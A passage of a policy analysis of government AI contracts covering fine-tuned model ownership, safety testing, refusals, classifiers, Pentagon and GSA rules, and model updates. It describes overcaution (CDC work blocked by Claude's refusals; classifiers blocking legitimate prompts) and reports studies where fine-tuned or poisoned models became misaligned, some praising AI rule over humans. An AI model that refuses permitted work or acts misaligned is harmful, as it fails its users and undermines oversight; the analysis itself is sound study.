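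The final text meets some of the objections about ownership. Background Data now includes material that a vendor developed independently of the contract, even after the contract began. A developer that improves its base model at its own expense while serving an agency therefore has a stronger claim to the improvement. The definition of the government's data outputs no longer covers the vendor's underlying Background Data or other companies' proprietary data.

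Will describes the final changes without mentioning any to the government's ownership of Custom Developments, so the June terms may have survived. Agencies and vendors should still check the clause in their own contract instead of relying on either draft.

Fine-tuning can also bring a developer under the clause. If an integrator sends agency records to the developer for fine-tuning, the developer is handling government data and doing AI development for the contract, so the integrator must pass the clause's duties on to the developer.

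### When nobody can separate the contributions

Suppose an agency pays a developer to fine-tune all the weights of its commercial model on 300,000 workplace-injury claims, under the terms of the March draft. To preserve the model's general skills, the developer mixes the claims with its own private training examples. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives the total change, but it can't separate the effect of the agency's claims from that of the developer's examples, because each training step builds on earlier steps that used both.

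Each side could claim the fine-tuned model. The agency could cite the draft's promise of exclusive use, which covered "customized or enhanced models". The developer could answer that the draft let it keep the base model, and that the fine-tuned model has nearly all of the base model's capabilities. If the agency got the whole model to use as it liked, it would acquire a very expensive product for the price of a fine-tuning job. If the developer kept it, the developer would have a model trained on confidential claims it had promised not to exploit.

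Under the most natural reading of the draft, neither side could keep using the model after the contract, because the agency's licence to the base model would have expired and the developer could not benefit from the custom part. An agency that wants a different result has to negotiate it at the start, for example by getting a licence to run the combined model on government machines for five more years.

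If the developer had kept the fine-tuned model in a separate file, it could delete the model fairly easily by erasing that file and its backups and going back to the saved base model. BSA objected that developers cannot isolate or remove particular data from a trained model. That is a strong objection to removing one claimant's records while keeping everything else the model has learned, but it is weaker here because the developer can discard the whole file.

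Deletion is harder if the agency's data has spread beyond the fine-tuned model. The developer might have used that model to write training examples for another model, or trained a smaller model to imitate it. Both would probably count as "derivatives" that the vendor had to delete. If the examples had gone into the developer's next commercial model, full deletion could mean withdrawing a product that thousands of customers use. The developer would resist, and the agency might not know that the derivatives existed. The ban on training other models with government data therefore protects the agency more than the promise to delete does.

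An agency can test whether a later model reproduces passages from the agency's claims. A long match with text that was never public would be good evidence of a breach, but finding no match would prove little. The agency would have to rely on the developer's certificate for anything the test couldn't detect.

Deletion can also cause problems for the agency, because if a claimant appeals a decision two years later, investigators may need the exact model that advised on it. The March draft let the government make exceptions to deletion, so the agency could direct the vendor to keep a sealed copy for audits.

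An adapter trained only on the agency's data avoids most of these disputes. The government can take the adapter, the developer can keep the base model, and deletion means erasing a small file. The contract should name the exact base version, forbid the developer from adding its own examples to the training data without agreement, and keep the old base model available long enough for the agency to train a replacement adapter. Full fine-tuning may be worth the extra legal trouble if the agency has a very large dataset and the adapter performs noticeably worse.

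### What fine-tuning does to safety

Further training can weaken a model's refusals even if nobody intends it to. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on an ordinary set of instructions and answers. Its rate of harmful responses to test prompts rose from roughly 5% to roughly 30%.

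Later experiments found changes well beyond refusals. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some that praised the idea of AI ruling over humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

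In the same study, the researchers trained another copy on the same flawed code, but changed the requests so that users said they needed it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. That copy gave almost no misaligned answers, so the apparent purpose of the code mattered as well as its content. The first model still refused most plainly harmful requests, so an agency that tested only refusals could have missed the problem.

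Adapters carry this risk too. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained open-weight models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. They could produce the effect with a single rank-one adapter, which would have only 16,384 numbers for the 8,192 by 8,192 matrix above. A contract should therefore not exempt small adapters from testing.

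Developers can sometimes repair a misaligned model with little additional training, provided someone notices the problem. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its behaviour.

The 2025 experiments used deliberately harmful material and mostly models older or smaller than those agencies buy today, so they do not show how often ordinary government fine-tuning goes wrong. But an agency's archives may contain outdated medical guidance or flawed code, and a clerk assembling a training set may not recognise either.

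Checking the training data helps but cannot replace tests of the finished model. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still misalign a model. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke and colleagues, November 2026) found that poisoned data can remain effective when diluted with clean data. An agency therefore cannot assume that a training set is safe just because most of its records are sound.

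### Who should retest, and who answers for the result

A developer's published safety results apply to the version of the model it tested and the safeguards used with it. Once someone changes the weights, those results are only a starting point for assessing the altered model. An agency should not cite them as evidence that its altered version is safe, and the developer should state which version it tested.

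Whoever fine-tunes the model should test the new version first, because they know what changed and can still correct it. The agency should then run its own tests before deploying the model, because it knows the actual users and tasks and has less reason than a paid contractor to overlook a poor result. If the agency did the fine-tuning itself, a separate office or an outside laboratory should run the second round of tests.

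Even when the developer has not done the fine-tuning, it can supply the original safety tests and the base model's scores so that the agency can compare the two versions on the same prompts. Some tests may need to stay secret so that nobody can train a model to pass them. The developer could run those tests itself if the agency gives it temporary access to the altered model.

A short test can easily miss a rare failure. If a fine-tuned model fails on 1% of a certain kind of prompt, the chance that it passes all 100 randomly chosen prompts of that kind is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Bringing that chance below 5% takes about 300 prompts.

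Liability is less settled. The March draft did not address harm caused by a model the customer had altered. It required vendors to pay reasonable decommissioning costs if the government ended a contract because the vendor had broken the clause's bias rules. Will reports that the final clause caps decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order after a termination for cause. That cap would not determine who compensates someone harmed by an altered model.

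The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement told GSA, "Contractors can only be responsible for matters within their control." That principle is sensible for altered models too. The developer should answer for faults the base model already had, especially ones it knew about and did not disclose. The party that chose the training data and ran the fine-tuning should answer for faults the training introduced. If the developer did that work on an agency's order, it should not escape responsibility just because the government owns the result.

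The law may protect the developer more than this principle would. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court shielded military contractors from some lawsuits over design defects. The defence applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about and the government did not. A developer that fine-tuned a model to the Pentagon's order might try this defence, but it would have to persuade a court that a language model's behaviour can be specified precisely enough.

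Vendors' commercial terms commonly exclude liability for faults caused by a customer's changes. An agency that plans to fine-tune should negotiate for the developer to remain liable for faults in the base model, and should keep an unaltered copy to test after an accident. Without that copy, the two sides may never establish which of them introduced the fault.

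## Who sets refusals, classifiers and usage limits

A developer can try to stop a government from using its model in a certain way by forbidding the use in a contract, blocking it with a classifier, or training the model to refuse. These limits take effect at different times, and different people can remove them.

| | Usage policy | Classifier | Trained refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it takes effect | After the use, through a claim or termination | As the prompt or answer passes through | As the model writes its answer |
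| Who can change it | The parties to the contract | Whoever runs the serving software | Whoever can retrain or replace the model |
| If the weights move to another machine | It still binds those who signed it | It stays behind unless someone installs it again | It moves with the weights |

A developer can enforce a usage policy only after someone discovers a breach. If an agency agrees not to use a model to screen job applicants but does so anyway, the model will still rank them. The developer often can't see the agency's prompts, so it may never find out. If it does, it can claim damages or end the contract, but by then the agency has already hired people.

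A classifier can stop a forbidden use before it happens, but it also blocks legitimate work. Suppose an agency sends a million prompts a month, of which 1,000 serve a forbidden purpose. A classifier that catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will stop 950 forbidden prompts and 9,990 legitimate ones, so more than 90% of the prompts it blocks will be legitimate. The operator can reduce that share by raising the risk score required to block a prompt, but then more forbidden prompts get through.

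A refusal trained into a model works even on a copy the developer cannot reach. It is also imprecise, because the model has to infer who is asking and why from the wording of the prompt. It may refuse an epidemiologist's question because it resembles a terrorist's, or answer a dangerous question that someone has rephrased.

### What each side could change at the CDC

In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention encountered refusals while using the commercial version of Claude, which is limited by its training, classifiers and a usage policy. A usage policy cannot block a prompt, so the refusals must have come from the model's training or from a classifier. The District Court does not specify which.

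If a classifier caused the refusals, whoever ran it could have exempted the CDC or raised the score needed for a block, but the CDC could only have asked for these changes. If the refusals came from training, the integrator could have added a system prompt explaining that the users were public health specialists, and Anthropic could have supplied a version trained to refuse less. The CDC could have reworded its prompts or switched to another company's model. Better contract terms could have given Anthropic a deadline for the repair, but would not themselves have fixed the problem.

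The repair took some time. In emails with the Pentagon that began on 4 December 2025, Anthropic described the problem as "now almost resolved". Government lawyers later cited the incident repeatedly in their case against the company. The court found no evidence that the CDC thought Anthropic had introduced the limits maliciously or carelessly, or that the agency was unhappy with the solution. Still, the incident gives some support to the Pentagon's general worry about suppliers' limits, because the CDC could not do some of its lawful work with the model until Anthropic helped.

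### The Pentagon's "any lawful use" rule

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, set out to remove usage limits from military purchases in a memo of 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

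The contract language sets what the military may do with the model, but it does not change the model's classifiers or trained refusals. A developer that has agreed to it can no longer claim a breach when the military uses the model in a lawful way that the developer dislikes.

Hegseth's sentence about models is harder to interpret. "Usage policy" normally means contract terms, so the sentence may mostly repeat the instruction about contracts. Tillipman thinks it can reasonably also cover technical guardrails and refusals, since the Pentagon would not want to rely on a model that refuses a lawful military request. The memo's attitude to risk supports this reading, because Hegseth told staff to accept that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not fully follow human intentions.

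In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to deploy AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use", as Vincent reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026).

President Trump went further in June with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system their personnel depend on, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but can grant waivers of up to a year.

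The memorandum lets agencies pursue this aim through contract clauses "or other means". A clause can forbid a company from using a capability, but an agency usually has to change who runs the system to remove the capability.

### What OpenAI's terms permit

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026 and published excerpts the next day. The excerpts allow the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes", as long as the use fits the law, the military's operational needs and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". They also limit its use in autonomous weapons, surveillance, domestic policing and high-stakes decisions, but define most of these limits by reference to existing law and Pentagon policy.

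For example, the model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If Pentagon policy stopped requiring human control of some weapon, and no law required it, this sentence would no longer forbid the model from directing that weapon independently. OpenAI says later changes of this kind would not loosen the limits. Tillipman, in Washington Technology, finds some support for this in the published text, which gives the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons a date of 25 January 2023. However, that date appears in a sentence about testing, while the sentence about human control mentions "Department policy" without a date.

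The difference began to matter in practice in June, when Trump's memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. Even the 2023 version offers limited protection. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

A contract that only restates the law can still be useful to a developer. Tillipman explains that OpenAI generally could not sue the government for violating someone else's constitutional rights. But if the contract repeats the constitutional limit, OpenAI can treat a violation as a breach of contract.

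The agreement drew strong criticism. Hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users boycotted OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the deal was "rushed", and on 2 March OpenAI announced additional language on surveillance. The new text begins "Consistent with applicable laws" and provides that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans.

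The opening phrase could mean that the ban is consistent with the law, in which case it might also cover surveillance the law permits. It could also mean that the ban covers only surveillance that is already illegal, which would add little to the law. Tillipman favours the narrower reading because the agreement generally defines its limits by law and leaves the Pentagon to interpret the law.

OpenAI has a reasonable reply in the next sentence of the amendment, where the Pentagon accepts that the limit covers deliberately tracking Americans with commercially acquired personal data. US agencies have often bought such data without the warrant they would need to collect it themselves. The parties would hardly have needed this sentence if they had wanted only to restate the law.

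The word "intentionally" leaves a larger gap. Suppose an analyst asks the model to map a foreign arms dealer's contacts using purchased phone-location records, and the answer includes the movements of 40 Americans. The analyst did not intend to monitor them, so the Pentagon could argue that the agreement allows the query. The word "deliberate" in the agreement's next sentence does not close the gap. Tillipman suggests defining domestic surveillance to include such foreseeable by-products, or requiring special procedures whenever they appear.

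OpenAI also says the Pentagon has promised not to let its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, use the service without a new agreement. The amended clauses OpenAI published do not include this promise.

### When a safety layer blocks a lawful use

OpenAI relies heavily on its technical safeguards to keep the Pentagon within these limits. It has refused to supply models without safety training, and it claims full discretion over the classifiers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo that the news site The Information published.

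If a classifier blocked a Pentagon request for help with a lawful cyber operation, the Pentagon could argue that the contract permits all lawful purposes, so OpenAI has to adjust the classifier. OpenAI could answer that the permission depends on "well-established safety and oversight protocols" and that its classifiers are part of them. But the published text does not specify whose protocols these are. The words "full discretion" come from OpenAI's description of the agreement, not from the passages it quotes. On this evidence, neither side has a clearly better case.

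The problem is likely to come up often. In the imaginary agency above, a classifier with a 1% error rate blocked almost 10,000 legitimate prompts a month.

Whoever runs the classifier has more power at the moment of use, because a blocked prompt stays blocked until the operator acts. The Pentagon has more power over a longer period because it can take its work elsewhere. Emil Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic's models by September (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

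According to Tillipman, Altman told employees that at least one competitor, presumably xAI, would in effect offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. He hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to keep working with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them".

Trump's June memorandum strengthens the Pentagon's position further. If OpenAI can tighten a classifier whenever it likes, it arguably has the capability to prevent the military from using a system it depends on. A classifier update might also count as a material modification that needs the government's approval. OpenAI could respond that blocking one prompt does not prevent use of the system as a whole, and that the memorandum also requires AI to be reliable and controllable.

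The contract could let a named official override a block for a stated purpose, with a record that both sides can examine later. This would avoid delays, but, much like a usage policy, it would leave the developer with remedies only after the use. The Pentagon is likely to object if an override requires the developer's consent. Michael described a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the company's bans. He portrayed this offer to allow exceptions as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations.

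### GSA's no-refusal rule

Under GSA's March 2026 draft clause for civilian purchases, an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The draft added that this did not require the vendor to retrain the model or alter its weights. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* interprets the rule to mean that a vendor's guardrails and content moderation could not block lawful government tasks.

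A vendor could have largely complied with both halves by removing the limits outside the weights. It could have set its classifiers to record prompts instead of blocking them and rewritten the system prompt to encourage full answers. It could also have offered an existing version of the model that refuses less, as Anthropic could with Claude Gov, because that takes no new training. The vendor's usage policy would have mattered little, since the draft clause overrode any conflicting terms.

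Some trained refusals would have remained. The agency could have argued that these were still "based on" the vendor's policies, because those policies had shaped the training. But it could not have used the rule to demand retraining, which is often the only reliable way to remove such refusals.

The exception for weights could therefore have encouraged developers determined to keep a limit to move it from a classifier into the weights. That would have been a worse safeguard, including for an agency in the CDC's position, because a developer can adjust a classifier for a single customer, whereas a refusal in the weights affects everyone who uses that version and is much harder to correct.

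The term "discretionary" was also too vague. A model's refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent may be the vendor's own choice, even though almost everyone would approve of it, whereas its refusal to produce child sexual abuse imagery follows from criminal law. Read literally, the draft might have required a vendor to switch off its nerve-agent classifier for an agency that only manages office buildings. The agency and the vendor could have agreed to restore it in an individual order, because the draft let them revise this part of the clause that way.

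GSA did not regard every guardrail as an obstacle, since the same draft already required contractors to report changes that weakened them.

The June revision removed the no-refusal rule, as the law firm Wiley Rein notes in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). It also limited the government's licence to commercially available features and functions that the contract required. An agency would probably have had to accept the commercial model's refusals or negotiate something different. The revised clause still overrode conflicting vendor terms, but terms allowing refusals no longer conflicted with a general ban. An agency that needs a model for sensitive work should list the essential tasks in its order, preferably with sample prompts that the model must answer.

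### "Unbiased AI" as a contract requirement

Governments also try to decide how models behave. In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which stops federal agencies from using AI models that include "ideological biases or social agendas", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes them.

GSA's March draft put similar requirements into a contract as "Unbiased AI Principles". Vendors had to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a system answered factual questions truthfully, prioritised accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledged uncertainty. The system also had to be a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" that did not favour "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". The June revision kept the principles and explained further how they applied. Hegseth's January memo similarly banned models whose ideological "tuning" interfered with truthful answers. He ordered benchmarks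 for objectivity within 90 days and made them a primary criterion for buying models.

In GSA's March draft, these principles covered how a vendor "developed and monitored" its system, which would include training, so they applied to more of the model's development than the no-refusal rule did. The parties to an order could renegotiate the no-refusal rule but not the principles.

An agency can test truthfulness fairly well on settled facts. Neutrality is harder, and according to a commentary in Defense One (2026), developers can only approximate it. They might present several viewpoints, label biased outputs or treat people consistently across contexts. They might also have a chatbot refuse political questions, but a vendor that did so as a matter of policy would have broken the no-refusal rule in the same GSA draft.

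Whoever writes the test strongly influences what counts as neutral. GSA's draft let the government use its own benchmarks without disclosing them. Secrecy makes it harder for a vendor to train a model just to pass, but the vendor may not know why its model failed. The public also cannot check whether the test is partisan. A later administration could keep the same contract terms and name a different ideology.

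A buyer is entitled to specify the product it wants, which is different from a seller restricting how the buyer uses it. But the principles also ask for values of the government's own, which makes it harder to argue that the government only wants vendors' values out of its models. The fine-tuning experiments showed that training a model to change one behaviour can weaken others, so an agency that orders a more neutral version should test that version's refusals again.

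### Who should have the final say

Hegseth's argument depends on democratic accountability. Voters elect the president, who appoints the military's civilian leaders, and those officials answer for its operations. If a supplier's contract can rule out a lawful operation, an unelected company has taken over part of their decision. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" over the military. At a meeting on 24 February he called its concerns "understandable" but insisted other suppliers would never have such a veto.

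The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, makes a similar argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline to sell to it. He objects to a company that becomes embedded in military systems and still reserves "a private veto over lawful operations". In its brief, the institute adds that a supplier's power to withhold or alter its technology is an operational risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage.

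"Veto" is a strong word for a usage policy that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. It would describe OpenAI's classifiers better. The Pentagon could also choose another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move off Claude. Accountability to voters is also weaker when both an operation and the legal advice behind it are secret.

The argument about dependence is more persuasive. Once commanders rely on a model, a disagreement over its terms could disrupt an operation. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive had asked a military software supplier about Claude's use in one operation. Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection, but the question alone worried the Pentagon. That is a good reason to settle the limits before deployment and to keep a second supplier ready, though it does not show that suppliers should have no limits at all.

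In emails to Michael, Amodei maintained that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given how grave a mistake might be. He said Anthropic based its proposals on its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and he accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon. Vincent cites outside research that offers some support for his concern, with evidence that AI models acting as military decision-makers tend to escalate rapidly under time pressure.

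This knowledge gives a developer a strong reason to warn the Pentagon and share its test results, but a weaker reason to forbid a use altogether. The Pentagon knows its own missions, tests each version of Claude and might reasonably accept a model's error rate if exhausted soldiers make more mistakes. Anthropic cannot see how the military uses Claude, so it has little direct evidence of how the model performs there. A permanent ban could also outlast the weakness that justified it.

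On surveillance, Amodei relied less on technical knowledge. He warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than a user intended, but he also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He may well be right about the law, but building a model does not give a company special authority to decide how much surveillance a democracy should allow. Anthropic also objected on grounds of conscience, telling the court that giving up its limits would "contradict our deeply held values". A company can refuse to sell on those grounds whether or not it knows more than the buyer.

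The Pentagon and Anthropic mainly disagreed over who may accept the risk that the model fails. They were closer on the facts than their public statements suggested. In the exchanges the District Court describes, Hegseth did not argue that Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and Amodei did not claim a general right to approve operations. The Pentagon responded to the dispute by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. One court set aside the designation, but an appeals court later upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

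Tillipman thinks Congress and the courts should settle these questions, rather than a company and the Pentagon by private contract. A contract binds only the parties that sign it, so two companies' models may come with different surveillance limits. The parties can also change it quickly and without public debate. OpenAI and the Pentagon rewrote terms on domestic surveillance within days, and Altman announced the change on social media.

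She adds in Washington Technology that public debate has focused on companies restricting the government and neglected the government's failure to obtain audit rights, data protection and transparency. If the government punishes companies for bargaining hard, they will be less willing to object when it proposes inadequate terms.

Congress legislates slowly, and no statute could sensibly set a classifier's threshold. Government lawyers would also be the first to interpret a new law, often in secret, just as they interpret OpenAI's contract. But if Congress prohibits a use, every contract that allows "any lawful use" immediately stops allowing it, whichever company supplied the model.

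### What Congress is considering

The Senate Armed Services Committee took this approach in its version of the defence bill for fiscal 2027, which it completed on 10 June. The Arms Control Association reports that the bill would require autonomous weapons to let human operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and to record how they selected targets. The bill would also prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and would create a repository of failures and near misses.

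These provisions concern the Pentagon's own conduct and would not settle whether a supplier may set stricter limits. The committee's text is less specific about domestic surveillance than rival Democratic proposals, so it would leave much of the gap that worried Amodei. Only the committee had approved the Senate version by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

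A separate Senate bill from Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand would require developers to tell the Pentagon more about their models. It would apply to companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million, subject to other conditions. They would have to report past evasions of safeguards, unprompted autonomous actions and other worrying behaviour, and certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate. A company that discovered a material vulnerability or worrying conduct would have seven days to report it, Vincent writes. The Pentagon would then have more of the knowledge behind Amodei's case for limits, but it could still use the model.

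## Updates, model retirement and monitoring

A developer can replace a model within months of an agency approving it. The new version may refuse different requests and make different mistakes, so the agency can't rely on its earlier tests. The agency needs to know whether it can reject the new version and how long it has to test it. It also needs someone to watch for faults that those tests miss.

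### One replacement from start to finish

Claude Gov is the best-documented example of how a model changes inside a closed government system. Anthropic trains a successor and supplies it to the Pentagon or its main contractor, and then can no longer access that copy. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test the model's security and evaluate its behaviour. According to the District Court, testers compare its answers with a baseline and with human answers. At this stage, Anthropic only responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

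Suppose testers give both versions the same 1,000 prompts, and the old model answers 900 acceptably and the new one 920. The new model does better overall, but it may have succeeded on 70 prompts that the old one failed and failed on 50 that the old one handled well. Those 50 deserve the closest attention because staff have learned to trust the system with that kind of work. The Pentagon could ask Anthropic for a better version, adjust the system prompt or not use the new model for those tasks.

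After the tests, the Pentagon decides whether to approve the model for operational use. Pentagon systems generally also need an authorisation to operate, in which a senior official formally accepts the security risks of running them. A large change can reopen that decision. Other checks are not repeated for each model. For example, Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months of vetting, but it applies to the company rather than to individual models.

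The integrator then connects the new model to its applications. A careful integrator moves a small group of users first and keeps the old model running so everyone can switch back if something breaks. Finally, the host saves any copy the agency needs for later appeals and shuts the old version down.

The Pentagon can refuse an update by leaving the old model in place. Anthropic can decline to supply a successor but cannot force one onto the Pentagon's systems. In his March memo on the supply chain risk, Emil Michael warned that Claude could "drift", or degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. On the Pentagon's systems, new training can reach Claude only through a new version, which the Pentagon can test first.

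Refusing updates for long is risky because attackers keep finding prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and the old version stays vulnerable to them even if the developer has trained its successor to resist them. But an agency that updates too quickly may deploy a model before anyone has noticed what it does worse than the old one.

### When the developer hosts the model

In a hosted service, the developer or cloud host can make the same change overnight. Applications request a model by name. Some names refer to one fixed version, and others to whichever version the developer currently recommends. If an application uses a name that isn't tied to a fixed version, it can start getting answers from a different model without any action by the agency. Even when the version is fixed, the host may be able to alter a classifier or the serving software.

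A small change in a model's output can disrupt software that relies on it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 the same programming problems. The share of answers that ran as code without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the newer version put extra formatting marks around its code. A person could have ignored the marks, but software that ran the answers automatically would have failed much more often.

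An agency can refuse a change of this kind only while the host keeps the old version available. National security agencies have a stronger formal position, because Trump's June memorandum directs them to ensure that companies do not materially modify a system without agency approval, but they still have to find out about the change.

### The notice GSA asked for

GSA's March 2026 draft clause for civilian agencies would have required contractors to use "reasonable effort" to let the government use the old and new versions of a model side by side, so it could compare them before the old one was replaced. Contractors would also have had to report changes that weakened the model's guardrails. GSA's June revision expanded these terms, as Letson and colleagues describe.

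| Event | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a model | At least 30 days' parallel access for a major version and 15 for a minor one, with reasonable effort | 30 days' notice, and parallel access for a minimum period |
| A change that materially weakens guardrails, increases bias or makes answers less truthful | Notice within seven days of identifying it | Kept |
| Other planned material changes | 30 days' notice of certain changes, such as a new service provider | 30 days' notice of any that affect the service |
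| Emergency changes | No separate term | Immediate notice, then details of any way to repair or reverse the change |

The March draft did not define a major version, so a developer could have halved the test period by calling a large change minor. The seven-day rule also did not require developers to warn the agency before a change. If a developer weakened a guardrail on 1 May and identified the effect on 21 May, it could have waited until 28 May to tell the agency. By then, staff would have used the model with the weaker guardrail for almost four weeks.

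An integrator may never identify the change. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement told GSA that contractors who build on another company's model often hear of changes only if the developer publishes release notes. It pointed out that the June draft's paragraph on version changes required only reasonable efforts, and asked GSA to apply that standard to the other notices. The Coalition describes an integrator's position fairly, but an agency that accepts the reasonable-efforts standard needs either a promise of notice from the developer or tests that can detect a change without notice.

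BSA objected that sending each contracting officer 30 days' notice would effectively force companies to maintain a separate government version of products they update continuously. It wanted companies to use ordinary release notes instead, which would save effort, but a busy official could miss something important in them. BSA also warned that a 30-day wait could delay urgent security patches. The June draft's separate emergency rule seems to address most of that concern, and an explicit exemption for patches would remove any doubt.

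The final clause still combines notice of model changes with access to the successor and testing by the buyer, according to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026). Zava, who writes about technology management, recommends the same structure to private companies, because knowing when a model will be retired does not help customers much if they cannot try the replacement. The March draft let agencies and contractors revise the notice and access terms in individual orders, so an agency with complicated applications could have asked for 90 days.

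### The Pentagon's 30-day target

Hegseth's January memo puts more weight on speed. Under the heading "AI Model Parity", he wrote that the Pentagon "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He ordered its Chief Digital and AI Office to agree with vendors on a schedule that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". The memo makes this "a primary procurement criterion for future model acquisition".

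The order, read literally, requires a process that can deliver a new model in 30 days, and leaves the Pentagon free to reject a model that fails its tests. But if vendors compete on delivery speed and officials report on deployment speed, a tester who asks for another month will be under pressure to give way. The memo lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers". It also creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. Courtney notes that the fiscal 2026 defence act imposes binding requirements alongside the memo, and the board could not waive those.

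Whether testing fits into 30 days depends largely on how much of it needs people. A computer can run thousands of prompts in an afternoon and check answers that have a known solution, but an intelligence assessment needs an expert reader. If 3,000 answers take ten minutes each to judge, the work comes to 500 hours. Ten experts working on it six hours a day would need nearly two weeks, including weekends. The Pentagon also has to move the model onto its networks, test its security, check the applications and authorise the result. A single serious failure could use up the remaining time, because the developer, such as Anthropic, would have to train another model and the Pentagon would have to test it too.

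Thirty days is probably enough for a model that drafts routine letters, but it seems too short for one that helps commanders choose targets, unless testing starts before the public release. Anthropic briefed senior officials on its Mythos model before offering it to anyone outside the company, and the Pentagon could ask vendors for test copies at that stage. The memo does not specify when the 30 days begin for a model like Claude Gov, which Anthropic does not release to the public.

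An agency can meet the parity target and still use GSA's parallel access. It could give the new model to its first users on day 30 and keep the old one running until day 60, which would leave a month to compare the two in real work. If it instead withdrew the old model on day 30, it would meet the target but have no model to go back to.

Trump's June memorandum may eventually lead to firmer rules on testing. It gave the Pentagon, the National Security Agency's director and the director of national intelligence 120 days to write a joint strategy for managing AI risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The strategy is meant to set baseline security practices, which could include minimum tests required regardless of deployment deadlines.

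### How long vendors keep old models

Without special terms, an agency gets the retirement policy the vendor offers everyone. In 2025 Anthropic promised in its developer documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Microsoft promised the same for generally available OpenAI models on its Azure cloud, but only 30 days for previews. Google scheduled one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro on its cloud for retirement exactly a year after the version's release in September 2024.

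The notice OpenAI gave before withdrawing models that year varied by product. In April it gave developers three months' notice that it would withdraw GPT-4.5, a preview model. In August it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5, then restored GPT-4o for paying users after complaints. An agency whose staff use a chat application may therefore get much less warning than one that connects its own software to the same company's models.

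Microsoft also let Azure customers choose whether their applications would move to a new version automatically when Microsoft changed the default, move only when the old version expired, or never move automatically. Customers who chose the last option kept full control until the retirement date, when the application stopped working. An agency needs to decide whether an untested model or no model would do more harm. The untested model is usually better for a tool that summarises news, but stopping may be safer for one that checks drug doses if pharmacists can do the work by hand.

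None of these notice periods is generous by government standards. An agency that needs four months to test and approve a replacement model cannot finish within 60 days, so it has to start testing before the vendor announces a retirement or negotiate a longer overlap. The vendor will probably charge for the overlap, because the old model occupies chips that could serve newer ones.

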